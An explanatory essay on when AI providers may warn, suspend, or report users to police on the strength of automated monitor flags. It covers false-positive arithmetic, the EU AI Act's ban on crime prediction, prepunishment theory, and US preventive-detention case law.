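# Due process for AI monitors that act on predicted harm

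## How AI monitors act before harm occurs

AI monitors automatically screen what people, and AI systems acting for them, do on an AI service, and score it for risk. Some are classifiers, programs trained to sort text or images into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Others are language models that read a whole conversation and judge it. The provider, the company that runs the service and its monitor, decides what follows a high score. It can warn the user, refuse the request, suspend the account or report the user to the police. If the monitor has flagged an AI agent (a system that takes actions for someone, such as running code or sending messages), the provider can stop the agent partway through its task.

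The provider intervenes because an attack or a theft looks likely, often before anyone has been hurt. When a government limits someone's liberty to prevent future harm rather than punish past conduct, the measure is called a preventive restraint, and courts have long argued about when it is allowed. AI providers began acting preventively more recently and mostly write their own rules for it, which leaves open when an intervention is justified and what the provider owes the people it stops.

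In practice, preventing harm overlaps with ordinary rule enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers threats, violence and weapons development, and people who break its rules may lose access to the company's systems. A user who asks for help with a bomb has therefore broken a rule, even if that user would never have built the bomb. The provider can describe the resulting ban as a penalty for the request or as a precaution against the bomb. Either way, the ban depends on a prediction, because the rule exists to prevent bombs from being built.

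### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post about violence and ChatGPT, describes the stages in general terms. As an invented example, suppose a user spends several evenings complaining to ChatGPT about a former manager, then asks when office car parks usually empty, then asks how far a hunting rifle is accurate. The user may be planning a murder, writing a thriller, or simply angry at the manager and also planning to hunt deer.

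The earliest safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still answer neutral questions about it. Neither the car park nor the rifle would call for a refusal on its own, but the sequence is worrying. OpenAI accepts that some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several conversations. A specially trained model therefore writes short factual summaries of serious safety concerns to carry that context forward. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

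Separate automated systems scan the same material. OpenAI's include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists several places besides the user's input where developers can attach monitors: the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, the final output, and the hardware the model runs on.

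Suppose the classifier gives the rifle conversation a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the provider acts depends on its threshold, the score at which it has decided to intervene. A provider can set several thresholds, perhaps a low one for sending a conversation to a reviewer and a higher one for blocking it at once. Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous users but also more harmless ones. OpenAI's April post contains no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell where the company sets its thresholds.

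Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it or give it low priority, escalate it for more detailed review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules, may commit violence, or both. A user who is writing a thriller should be cleared at this stage, as long as the text shows that they are writing one.

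If the reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Only some cases go on to a deeper investigation under structured criteria, where the company decides whether to notify the police. It notifies them when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

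Banning an account and reporting it to the police are separate decisions, and a provider can get one right and the other wrong. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting law enforcement to an account the company had banned the previous June.

Not every action the monitor triggers goes through a human reviewer. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. If that happens several times, the company may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The April description of trained staff weighing context is therefore accurate for bans and referrals but does not cover all of the monitor's effects.

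### What the provider can do

The interventions run, roughly, from mild to grave:

1. A warning leaves the user free to carry on. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), a warning covers both the possible violation and its possible consequences.
2. With a fallback, the provider sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user gets an answer, though probably a worse one. OpenAI does something similar within a single model: when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT becomes more conservative with information that someone could misuse, as described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).
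3. A block refuses the request or ends the conversation.
4. A suspension shuts the user out of the account for a day, for longer, or for good. In November 2026 OpenAI added screens to ChatGPT for people who seek material that sexualises children. They combine a warning, a pointer to specialist support and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).
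5. A referral is a report of the user to the police on the provider's own initiative.
6. A halt stops an AI agent in the middle of what it is doing.

The order is only a rough guide. A day's suspension is trivial for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes but serious for someone with a deadline that afternoon. Halting an agent that is drafting an email does almost no harm, but halting agents is at the bottom of the list because an agent may be halfway through a job that many people depend on, and a half-finished job can be worse than none. A gentler control is to require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts, which Bengio and colleagues note some developers do.

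Referral is the only one of these actions that the provider cannot take back. A provider can restore an account the next morning, but an appeal to it cannot undo time a person has spent in detention after a referral. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, recounts the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his queries and none of ChatGPT's replies.

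### Why most flags can be false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag. This happens when harm is so rare that even a small error rate among the harmless cases produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of monitored cases that are in fact harmful, is 0.001%. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented and fairly generous to the monitor.

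| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

The one dangerous user the monitor missed is a false negative. The 10,000 harmless users it flagged are false positives if the provider acts against them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 9 out of about 10,009, or 0.09%, which means the monitor flagged about 1,100 harmless users for every dangerous one.

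That result comes mostly from the base rate. If 10,000 of the million users engaged in some more common kind of misconduct, a monitor with the same error rates would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, a precision of about 48%. A provider that quotes a single accuracy figure therefore reveals very little about how often its monitor's flags are correct. Mass violence is rarer, so a smaller share of the flags for it would be correct.

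Human review helps a great deal. Suppose that reviewers read all 10,009 flagged cases, correctly uphold 90% of the dangerous ones, and make the mistake of upholding some small share of the harmless ones. The outcome depends heavily on that share:

| Harmless flags wrongly upheld | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
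| 0.1% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

In the middle row, review has raised precision more than eightyfold, but 12 out of 13 people who remain on the list are still harmless. For half of the remaining users to be dangerous, the reviewers would have to uphold only about 8 in every 10,000 flags on harmless users. The reviewers also cleared one in ten of the dangerous users they saw, so the two stages together catch 81% of dangerous users, compared with 90% for the monitor alone.

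Real review probably does worse than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the monitor's, but both read the same words, and a violent passage of fiction that misled the classifier may well mislead a person. The work is also tedious. At ten minutes a case, one reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the cases, and a reviewer who dismissed every case unread would be right 99.9% of the time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite research in which overseers failed to spot errors, failed to intervene effectively, or added inaccuracies and biases of their own. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

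The other way to raise precision is to build a better monitor. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images assigns each image a score to guide human reviewers. According to Technopolis News, early tests with partner companies showed that it cut the number of flags by 48% without missing any more abuse, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. The second finding follows from the first, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1.9. This spares reviewers and innocent users some false flags without letting more abuse through. But it is unclear from the reported figures whether precision rose from, for example, 40% to 80% or from 0.09% to 0.18%.

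The best-known figure in this area has the same gap. OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times from July to September 2026 but, as Rijo points out, did not disclose how many users or conversations these reports came from, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of its referrals or how many dangerous users it missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

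### Due process, and why it does not bind providers automatically

If a provider is bound to stop some harmless people, it matters how they can get the mistake corrected. Lawyers call the steps an authority owes people in this position procedural due process. Before or soon after the authority takes something important away from a person, it should tell the person what it is doing and why, hear their side, have someone impartial decide, and allow a review. Procedural due process covers how the authority decides but leaves open whether it should have the power at all, and a fair procedure can still end in a wrong decision. For the thriller writer, it would mean being told which messages caused the ban and having a chance to show the manuscript to someone who had not already made up their mind.

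In the United States, due process is a constitutional requirement. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. Both bind only governments. The Supreme Court has held that the Fourteenth Amendment does not reach private parties, a rule known as the state action doctrine and described in the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution. According to *State Action Doctrine*, the reasoning is that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, which can then control private conduct through statutes. Applying constitutional limits to everyone would also give courts a great deal of power over private life. Some scholars reject the distinction between state and private action, arguing that private rights depend on government enforcement,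 so no private decision is wholly free of the state.

Courts have not accepted that a service becomes a government by being large, regulated and open to the public. In the leading recent case, New York City had designated a private body to run public access television channels. According to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court compared that designation to a government licence, contract or monopoly. None of these makes a private company a state actor unless it performs a function that traditionally and exclusively belongs to government, and extensive regulation does not automatically make it one either. Justice Kavanaugh, in a passage quoted by Constitutional Law Reporter, added that opening one's property to other people's speech is not enough on its own. The case was about free speech, but due process claims raise the same threshold question of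 whether the defendant is a state actor. OpenAI's position looks stronger than the broadcaster's, since no city chose it to run ChatGPT.

A user whom a provider bans on a prediction therefore generally has no constitutional right to notice or a hearing. Any protections come from the provider's own policy or from statute. OpenAI says that it "may" notify users of its reasons, but does not commit to doing so. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to report on ChatGPT Search using the European Commission's templates, which it does in its *Transparency Report 2025*. Beyond these, a user can only argue by analogy that a company that restrains people as governments do should follow the same rules. That argument may be a good one, but a court will not enforce it without some law behind it.

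A judge who orders a provider to close an account or hand over messages is exercising state power, so the order has to satisfy the Constitution even though a private company carries it out. Providers routinely receive government demands. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The 200 referrals differ from these requests because OpenAI initiated them itself.

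Informal pressure is harder to classify. If an official threatens to punish a provider unless it bans a certain user, treating the ban as a private choice would let the government do through a company what it may not do itself. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressuring insurers, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech the government dislikes. Officials may still criticise and persuade, and much of what they say to AI companies about dangerous users will fall between persuasion and threat. A user who challenges such a ban has to show that the official coerced the company, usually without having seen what they said to each other.

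A voluntary referral to the police does not make the provider part of the government. If American police search the rifle owner's house after a provider's tip, the Constitution governs the search and any arrest that follows, but not the ban that the provider imposed the evening before because of the same conversation.

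## Predicted harm and the case for acting on it

How much a provider has to guess before it intervenes depends on how far things have gone. Take again the ChatGPT user who complained about a former manager and then asked about car parks and rifles. A provider could have any of five grounds for stepping in:

1. A completed harm: the user has shot the manager and asks how to get blood out of a coat. The provider needs no prediction to act.
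2. An attempt: the user is waiting in the car park with a loaded rifle and asks how to clear a jam.
3. Preparation: the user has bought the rifle in order to shoot the manager and is working out when the car park empties. There is an aim and a step towards it, but also time to give up.
4. Conduct that suggests future harm: the user has written angrily about the manager for days and asked about rifles. Nobody else knows whether a plan exists.
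5. A profile: the user has written nothing alarming, but their age, location and habits resemble those of people who attacked someone in the past.

When a user has attempted or prepared for harm, the provider has to predict only that they will continue. When the user's conduct is merely suggestive, the provider also has to guess whether they intend harm, and when it relies on a profile, it bases that guess on what other people did. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice because monitors mostly see text. A question about when a car park empties reads the same whether the user has bought a rifle or wants a parking space.

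### Four hard examples

A novelist asks for a scene in which a pupil opens fire in a school. The text may contain the same elements as a real plan, such as a weapon, a building and a grudge. The request is suggestive conduct at most, and it is weak evidence of a planned attack because far more people write about shootings than commit them. The provider can reasonably leave out details that would work outside the novel, such as how to defeat a particular make of door lock. To ban the novelist, the provider needs evidence about the person, for example that the supposed novel has no plot but includes the timetable of a real school.

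A virologist asks how to make a virus grow better in human cells. This work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might send the same request. An AI provider that refuses has decided that nobody it cannot identify should have the answer, because the rare wrong recipient could do enormous damage. That risk may justify withholding the answer, but it cannot justify closing the account or calling the police, because the refusal is not based on any prediction about this particular virologist.

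Suppose a user describes gun violence to an AI for days. One more message, giving a date or naming a target, could turn this from suggestive conduct into preparation. Until then, the user may be fantasising, or may have survived a shooting and be unable to stop thinking about it. Ending the chat or answering more cautiously seems fair on this evidence, but a referral should wait for some sign that the user intends violence.

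The last user has done nothing except resemble past offenders. Suppose that people who share this resemblance are 20 times as likely to be dangerous as ordinary users. If 10 in every million ordinary users are dangerous, then 200 in every million of these are, or one in 5,000. The provider would restrict 4,999 harmless people for every dangerous one, and none of them could get the restriction lifted by behaving differently.

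### Is a policy ban a penalty or a prediction?

A provider can present a ban for breaking its usage policy as a penalty or as a precaution, as with the request for help with a bomb. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would end the ban. If the novelist sends in the manuscript and the provider restores the account, the ban was a precaution. If the provider replies that the message broke the rules whatever its purpose, the ban is a penalty. OpenAI's 24-hour suspensions, with permanent removal for repeat offenders, look like escalating penalties. Its test for notifying the police is an imminent and credible risk to others, which is explicitly a prediction.

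Many bans are imposed for breaking a rule that itself exists to prevent predicted harm, much like the criminal law on possession. Legislatures forbid people to own certain things because some of the owners would do harm with them. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, objects that such offences also intrude on people who intend no crime, or who would have changed their minds. A usage policy likewise forbids certain messages because some of the people sending them would do harm, and a reviewer only has to check whether a message breaks the rule. A fixed rule makes decisions more consistent and gives users some warning, but a harmless user can still be guilty of a violation.

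The ban is part penalty and part precaution, and the two parts need different defences. Kaiserman points out in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* that restraint that averts a crime cannot be punishment for that crime, because the crime never happens. The provider can therefore punish only the message. One ambiguous message deserves very little punishment, so a permanent ban rests mostly on the prediction of harm, which the provider should be able to defend.

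### The European line between conduct and profile

The European Union has written a distinction between conduct and profile into its AI Act. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. In July 2026 legislators added two, against AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator. The older ban on predicting crime, Article 5(1)(d), remains in force. It applies only when three conditions hold together:

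1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service "for this specific purpose", or uses it.
2. The system is one "for making risk assessments of natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies), and its purpose is "to assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence".
3. The assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or, alternatively, on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics".

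The ban has one express exception. It "shall not apply to AI systems used to support the human assessment" of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment "is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the three conditions on those facts as a high threshold.

The scope of the ban depends on the word "solely". Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system may fall outside the ban if it also takes other things into account, but these must be real, substantial and meaningful, so adding one token fact to a profile would not be enough. The Commission also treats it as profiling when a system applies a group profile, built from past offenders, to an individual. That describes the user in the last example almost exactly.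 According to *Recital 42* of the AI Act, the reason is that people should be judged on their "actual behaviour". It lists examples of traits that cannot support a prediction on their own, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

Assessing conduct can also count as profiling, because the Act takes its definition from EU data protection law, where profiling includes automated processing that analyses or predicts a person's behaviour. A monitor that reads a week of messages and scores how likely the writer is to shoot someone probably fits that definition, even though everything it read was conduct. To avoid the ban, the provider would want a human to assess facts linked to a crime. A message in which the user claims to have bought a rifle and chosen a date may point to such facts, if someone can verify them. A score for how resentful the user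 seems is a personality assessment, even if the monitor derived it from the user's own words.

It is also unclear how far the ban applies to a company that screens its own customers. The wording has no exemption for private firms, but most of the Commission's examples of crime prediction concern the police. Under the related ban on social scoring, the Commission allows online platforms to profile users for safety if the data is relevant and the consequences are proportionate to the user's misbehaviour. A monitor that checks messages against a usage policy therefore looks legally safer than one that ranks users as likely criminals.

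### The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Article 5(1)(d) rules out one basis for prediction without settling when a better one is good enough. The general argument for preventive restraint has four premises:

1. Harm is likely.
2. Restraint would avert it.
3. The harm averted outweighs the burden of the restraint.
4. It is permissible to make a responsible person bear that burden.

If all four hold, the restraint is justified. None of them is easy to establish.

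A person predicted to cause harm may still choose not to. Philosophers have tested this objection on an extreme case, punishment before the crime. In an example by Christopher New, retold in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025), a driver called Algy offers to pay a fine for speeding tomorrow, but only if Ben issues the ticket today. If Ben waits, Algy will flee the country. Ben writes the ticket and cashes the cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as promised. New argued that if Ben did nothing wrong, then perhaps the only thing stopping us from punishing people in advance is that we rarely know what they will do. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) calls this the epistemic constraint thesis.

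Saul Smilansky replied that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity" until he commits the offence, and that punishing him early fails to respect his capacity to do the right thing. New answered that if we know that Algy will speed, waiting is an empty gesture. Kaiserman agrees with New and argues that such knowledge does not require certainty. On a popular account of knowledge, Ben can know what Algy will do if Ben could not easily have been wrong about it.

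No provider that relies on a monitor is in Ben's position. In the earlier example of a million users, 12 out of 13 people on the list could still be harmless after human review. The provider does not know that any particular person on the list will attack anyone, so it cannot rely on New's answer. Kaiserman accepts that a chance to remain innocent may matter when, for all we know, the person will change their mind.

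However, Smilansky's objection is weaker against prevention than against punishment. Ben cannot stop an offence that he knows will happen, whereas prevention makes sense only if the outcome is still open. A provider that withholds advice about rifles leaves the user free to decide against a shooting and does not condemn them for one. The objection grows stronger as the restraint gets heavier, because a person in a cell has few choices left. The objection is therefore a good reason to try a warning or a cautious answer first.

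In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky argues that compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, have no principled way to resist punishing people in advance. Beebee replies that acting on foreknowledge need not offend ordinary intuitions, since on one common-sense reading of existing legislation, prosecutors already act on reasonable beliefs about what will happen if they do not intervene. The prosecutors' position is closer to a provider's than Algy's speeding ticket is, though the provider's beliefs still have to be reasonable.

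A correct prediction is useful only if the restraint works. OpenAI's chief executive apologised even though the company had banned the Tumbler Ridge account, because a ban does little more than stop someone from using ChatGPT. The user can move to another service or run an open model with no monitor. Restraint can also backfire. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) cites research by Mayson and colleagues in which pretrial detention of people charged with minor offences substantially increased their chance of a new charge within 18 months.

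Refusing to help a user can reduce the risk of harm without eliminating it. How much it helps depends on what the provider controls. Hunting forums explain how far a rifle is accurate, so refusing to answer that question achieves very little. Expert help with a dangerous virus is much harder to find elsewhere, so refusing it may make people safer. When a user is planning violence by ordinary means, a referral may be the only intervention with much chance of preventing it.

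To weigh the harm against the burden, Mayson works through an example with ten people, each with a 10% risk of committing an aggravated assault. Detaining one felony defendant until trial costs about $40,300, including an estimate for lost freedom, so detaining all ten costs $403,000. On average this prevents one assault, which costs the victim and society $119,812. The detention costs more than three times what it saves. It breaks even only when

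minimum risk = cost of restraining one person ÷ cost of the harm = $40,300 ÷ $119,812 ≈ 34%.

A ban costs a person far less than jail does. If losing an account costs the user $100 (an invented figure), the same formula justifies a ban at a risk of 0.08%, or about one in 1,200. The required risk would be even smaller for a mass shooting. Almost any mild restraint passes this test, which is a good reason to distrust the test. The costs to the person restrained are easy to underestimate. Mayson's example values freedom using a study of what defendants were willing to pay for bail, about $1,050 for 90 days, which is probably too low because many defendants could not raise more. Better figures would help, but they would not settle whether it is fair for about 1,200 harmless users to lose $100 each to protect a stranger.

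### Ferzan on who may be made to pay

The usual objection is that responsible adults should be free from coercion until they have at least begun to commit a crime. Lawyers often put this in terms of the presumption of innocence. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth accused governments of evading the presumption by imposing restraints through civil orders instead of criminal trials. Ferzan's example is the British control order, which let a minister restrict where terrorism suspects lived, worked and travelled on "reasonable grounds for suspecting" their involvement.

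Ferzan separates two claims people make about the presumption of innocence. The first is that only a criminal trial may judge guilt. She rejects this because civil regulators already make findings of fault, for instance in securities fraud cases, and few people object. The second is that the state owes people the same procedural protections whether it punishes or prevents. She takes this more seriously, and tentatively favours the criminal standard of proof for the restraints she has in mind. But she thinks mistakes in punishment and prevention differ. A wrongful conviction punishes an innocent person and may leave the real offender free. A wrongful preventive restraint may leave no offender at large, because nobody was planning a crime, while missing a real threat allows a harm that someone could have stopped.

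Ferzan's positive argument comes from self-defence. If a man points a gun at you and announces that he is going to kill you, you may shoot first. He cannot complain that he might have missed or changed his mind, because he chose to present himself as a threat. She calls him a culpable aggressor and says he is liable to defensive force, meaning that he has given up his right not to be stopped. The case is different if you are at the bottom of a well and an enemy pushes an innocent man down on top of you. The falling man will kill you unless you destroy him with a ray gun, but he has not given up any rights. If you may kill him, it is because nobody can fairly ask you to die in his place.

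Ferzan's *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) uses the aggressor's liability to fill a gap between criminal law, which generally waits for a crime, and civil commitment, which confines the mentally ill. A person becomes liable to preventive restraint by intending harm, or being willing to risk it without justification or excuse, and then acting to further that aim. Somebody must establish both facts and that the person still plans to go through with it. The restraint should target that particular crime, be reviewed at set times and end when the intention does. This at least partly answers Smilansky, because the aggressor has had his moral opportunity and has already begun to misuse it.

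Ferzan was writing about the state, but her conditions also work well for sorting the five grounds. Attempts and preparation meet them, a profile never does, and suggestive conduct meets them only once it reveals an aim. That aim is hard for a provider to identify, because an angry message may be a step towards violence, evidence of an intention, or only an expression of anger.

The falling man is a better model for the virologist, who has also given up no rights. If the provider may refuse the request, it is because answering everyone who makes it would put other people at too much risk. The provider then owes the virologist more than it would owe an aggressor, including, where practical, a way to prove who they are and get the answer.

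### Mayson's parity argument

A provider may assume, without further argument, that a user flagged by the monitor is a suspect and so has less claim to be left alone. American bail law contains a similar idea. Courts may detain some defendants before trial to prevent possible new crimes unrelated to the charge, a practice the Supreme Court upheld in principle in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Mayson asks why a pending charge should make any difference.

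Defendants whom Florida's pretrial tool classed as high risk had a six-month rearrest rate of 16%. Most people would be appalled if a state ran a risk tool on everyone who visited its Department of Motor Vehicles and proposed to briefly lock up anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. If that risk is too low to justify detaining the visitors, detaining the defendants needs some other justification.

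The alleged crime might justify restraining defendants. Perhaps they deserve less protection, have forfeited some of it, knew that restraint was a consequence of breaking the law, or owe their fellow citizens some reassurance. Mayson replies that all these arguments assume guilt, which no court has yet established. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. She grants that someone might defend restraint on the basis of probable guilt, but they would have to say which offences count, how strong the proof must be and how much restraint each offence permits.

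Another possible justification is that a state that releases a dangerous defendant bears responsibility for the harm that follows, as Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue. Mayson objects that this assumes the state had a right to hold the person in the first place. If health officials release a nurse from quarantine and the nurse assaults someone a week later, nobody blames the officials for the release. An arrest differs because it may warn the state that a person is dangerous. But the state's duty to prevent crime does not by itself give it the right to use every means of doing so. It could, for example, offer support services or reduce the opportunities for crime.

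The remaining possible reason to treat defendants differently is that restraining them may cost less. Restraint before trial has an end date, but trials can take years. Convicted defendants may get the time deducted from their sentences, but Mayson estimates that this argument applies to only about 6% of all defendants. Defendants are already in custody, which saves the cost of finding and arresting them. Mayson reruns the assault example with a generous allowance of $900 per arrest. The break-even risk is 33.64% for defendants and 34.39% for everyone else, a difference too small for existing risk tools to detect reliably.

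Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant preventively than to restrain anyone else who poses an equal risk. She calls this the parity principle. It follows from treating like cases alike, since only risk matters here and the two people pose the same risk. The state may therefore detain a defendant preventively only if the same risk would justify detaining any other member of the public. Mayson thinks some level of risk probably does justify detaining both. She suggests that heavy restraints require at least a substantial likelihood of serious violent crime within six months, but leaves open what percentage counts as substantial.

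A criminal charge can be evidence of risk, and so can a monitor's flag. But a provider should count the flag only once. If an earlier flag raises the provider's estimate of a user's risk from 1% to 3%, the provider should treat that user like anyone else at 3%, with no extra penalty for having been flagged.

The argument about responsibility matters especially after Tumbler Ridge, because a provider that noticed a user and did nothing can expect to be blamed. Awareness may well oblige the provider to act. American courts have held that therapists may have to warn the likely victims of a patient's foreseeable violence, and a provider could also direct the user to support or have a person read the conversation. But awareness alone does not justify a ban or a referral that the same risk would not justify for somebody else.

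The comparison between flagged users and defendants is imperfect because a provider already has the user's messages, while a court has yet to decide whether the defendant did anything. This makes the user's conduct easier to prove, but not their intent. Parity based on risk alone would also treat a user who writes threats the same as an equally risky user who only resembles past offenders. The EU's distinction is better on this point, because people can stop writing threats or explain them, but they cannot change their birthplace.

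Equal treatment of users flagged for similar conduct is a demanding test for a provider. Suppose a provider suspends an individual subscriber over messages that suggest a 2% risk of serious harm, but would leave a large corporate customer's account open after similar messages with the same risk. The risk alone then does not explain the suspension.

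## What the law requires before it restrains a dangerous person

Governments already jail people, commit them to hospital and take away their guns because of what they might do next. Courts have spent decades working out what a government must show before it does so. Their rules do not bind a private provider, but they are the most developed available for deciding when a prediction is good enough to act on.

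### Detention before trial

In March 1986 the authorities arrested Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro on charges that included extortion, fraud and conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains. They asked a judge to hold both men until trial, arguing that no bail conditions would keep the public safe. Most of their evidence came from wiretaps. Salerno challenged the credibility of the government's witnesses and called character witnesses. Cafaro called no witnesses and dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". Many users flagged for violent messages would want to make the same defence.

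The judge detained both men. An appeals court then held that the Constitution forbids locking people up simply to prevent future crimes. The US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), disagreed by six votes to three and upheld the statute, the Bail Reform Act of 1984. The Act allows detention only under these conditions:

1. Prosecutors may ask for detention only in certain cases, mainly crimes of violence, offences that carry life imprisonment or death, serious drug offences and some repeat offenders.
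2. They must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the defendant committed the crime charged.
3. The defendant gets a prompt hearing before a judge, and may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's.
4. Prosecutors must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety.
5. A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately.
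6. A separate statute on speedy trials limits how long the detention can last, and the jail must keep detainees apart from convicted prisoners where practicable.

The government may not punish anyone before conviction, so the Court had to decide whether this detention was punishment. Unless Congress expressly meant to punish, the answer depended on whether the detention had some other rational purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. Congress wanted to stop people on bail from committing crimes, which the Court considered a legitimate regulatory goal. Given the limits in the Act, the Court did not find the detention excessive and classed it as regulation.

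The Court then weighed the defendants' liberty against public safety. It called liberty "the norm" and detention without trial "the carefully limited exception". It held that a court may detain an arrestee who presents "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community", if the government proves the threat by clear and convincing evidence.

The decision is narrower than it may sound, because Salerno and Cafaro challenged the statute as a whole and the Court only needed to find its procedures adequate for at least some defendants. The Court also left open when a long detention would become punishment. It was less careful about prediction itself. It repeated an earlier statement that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct", but gave no figure for how often such predictions come true.

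Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the majority had avoided the constitutional problem by relabeling punishment as regulation. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night, and then letting courts impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. On the majority's reasoning, the curfew would be mere regulation because Congress meant to prevent crime, not to punish the unemployed.

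The majority could answer that such a curfew is excessive because it requires no proof that a particular unemployed person is dangerous. That answer is fair, but it means that a restraint is justified almost entirely by the limits on the power to impose it, and hardly at all by being called "regulatory". Likewise, a provider that calls a ban a safety measure has done little to justify the ban until it explains what limits it.

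Marshall also considered a defendant whom a judge finds dangerous but a jury then acquits. The state has to release the defendant, although the evidence of danger has not changed. Marshall concluded that the indictment itself was being treated as evidence that the defendant would soon commit some other crime. Justice John Paul Stevens, who also dissented, would not rule out a brief emergency detention of someone virtually certain to kill. But he argued that strong enough evidence of danger should justify detention whether or not the person faces a charge, a view close to Mayson's parity principle.

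Marshall also pointed out that Cafaro had become a government informant and been released on a $1 million bond, with the government's consent, before the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The government apparently stopped considering him too dangerous to release once he was useful, which casts doubt on its prediction. A provider would invite the same doubt if it restored a dangerous-looking account because the customer was valuable.

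### Civil commitment

Civil commitment confines people, usually in a psychiatric hospital, without convicting them of anything. It can last much longer than detention before trial, and the Supreme Court has set limits on it case by case.

Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness and had often threatened his parents. When his mother petitioned to have him committed indefinitely, he admitted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. The question for the US Supreme Court, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), was how sure a jury had to be. American law has three main standards of proof, which the Court explained as ways of dividing the risk of a mistake:

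| Standard | Typical use | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Disputes over money | Both sides, roughly equally |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud claims, deportation | Mostly the side seeking the order |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | Society, almost entirely |

The Court chose the middle standard as the minimum. It reasoned that a person facing indefinite confinement has far more to lose from a mistake than the state, so the two should not share the risk equally. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court admitted that it knew of no study comparing how juries apply all three standards, and it suspected that jurors understand the middle one least.

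Another reason the Court didn't require the criminal standard was that doctors, family and friends would keep watching the patient and could get a wrongful commitment corrected. This reasoning applies poorly to AI services because nobody checks whether a user's suspension was a mistake. A provider that wants to act on less than near-certainty therefore has to build those later checks itself.

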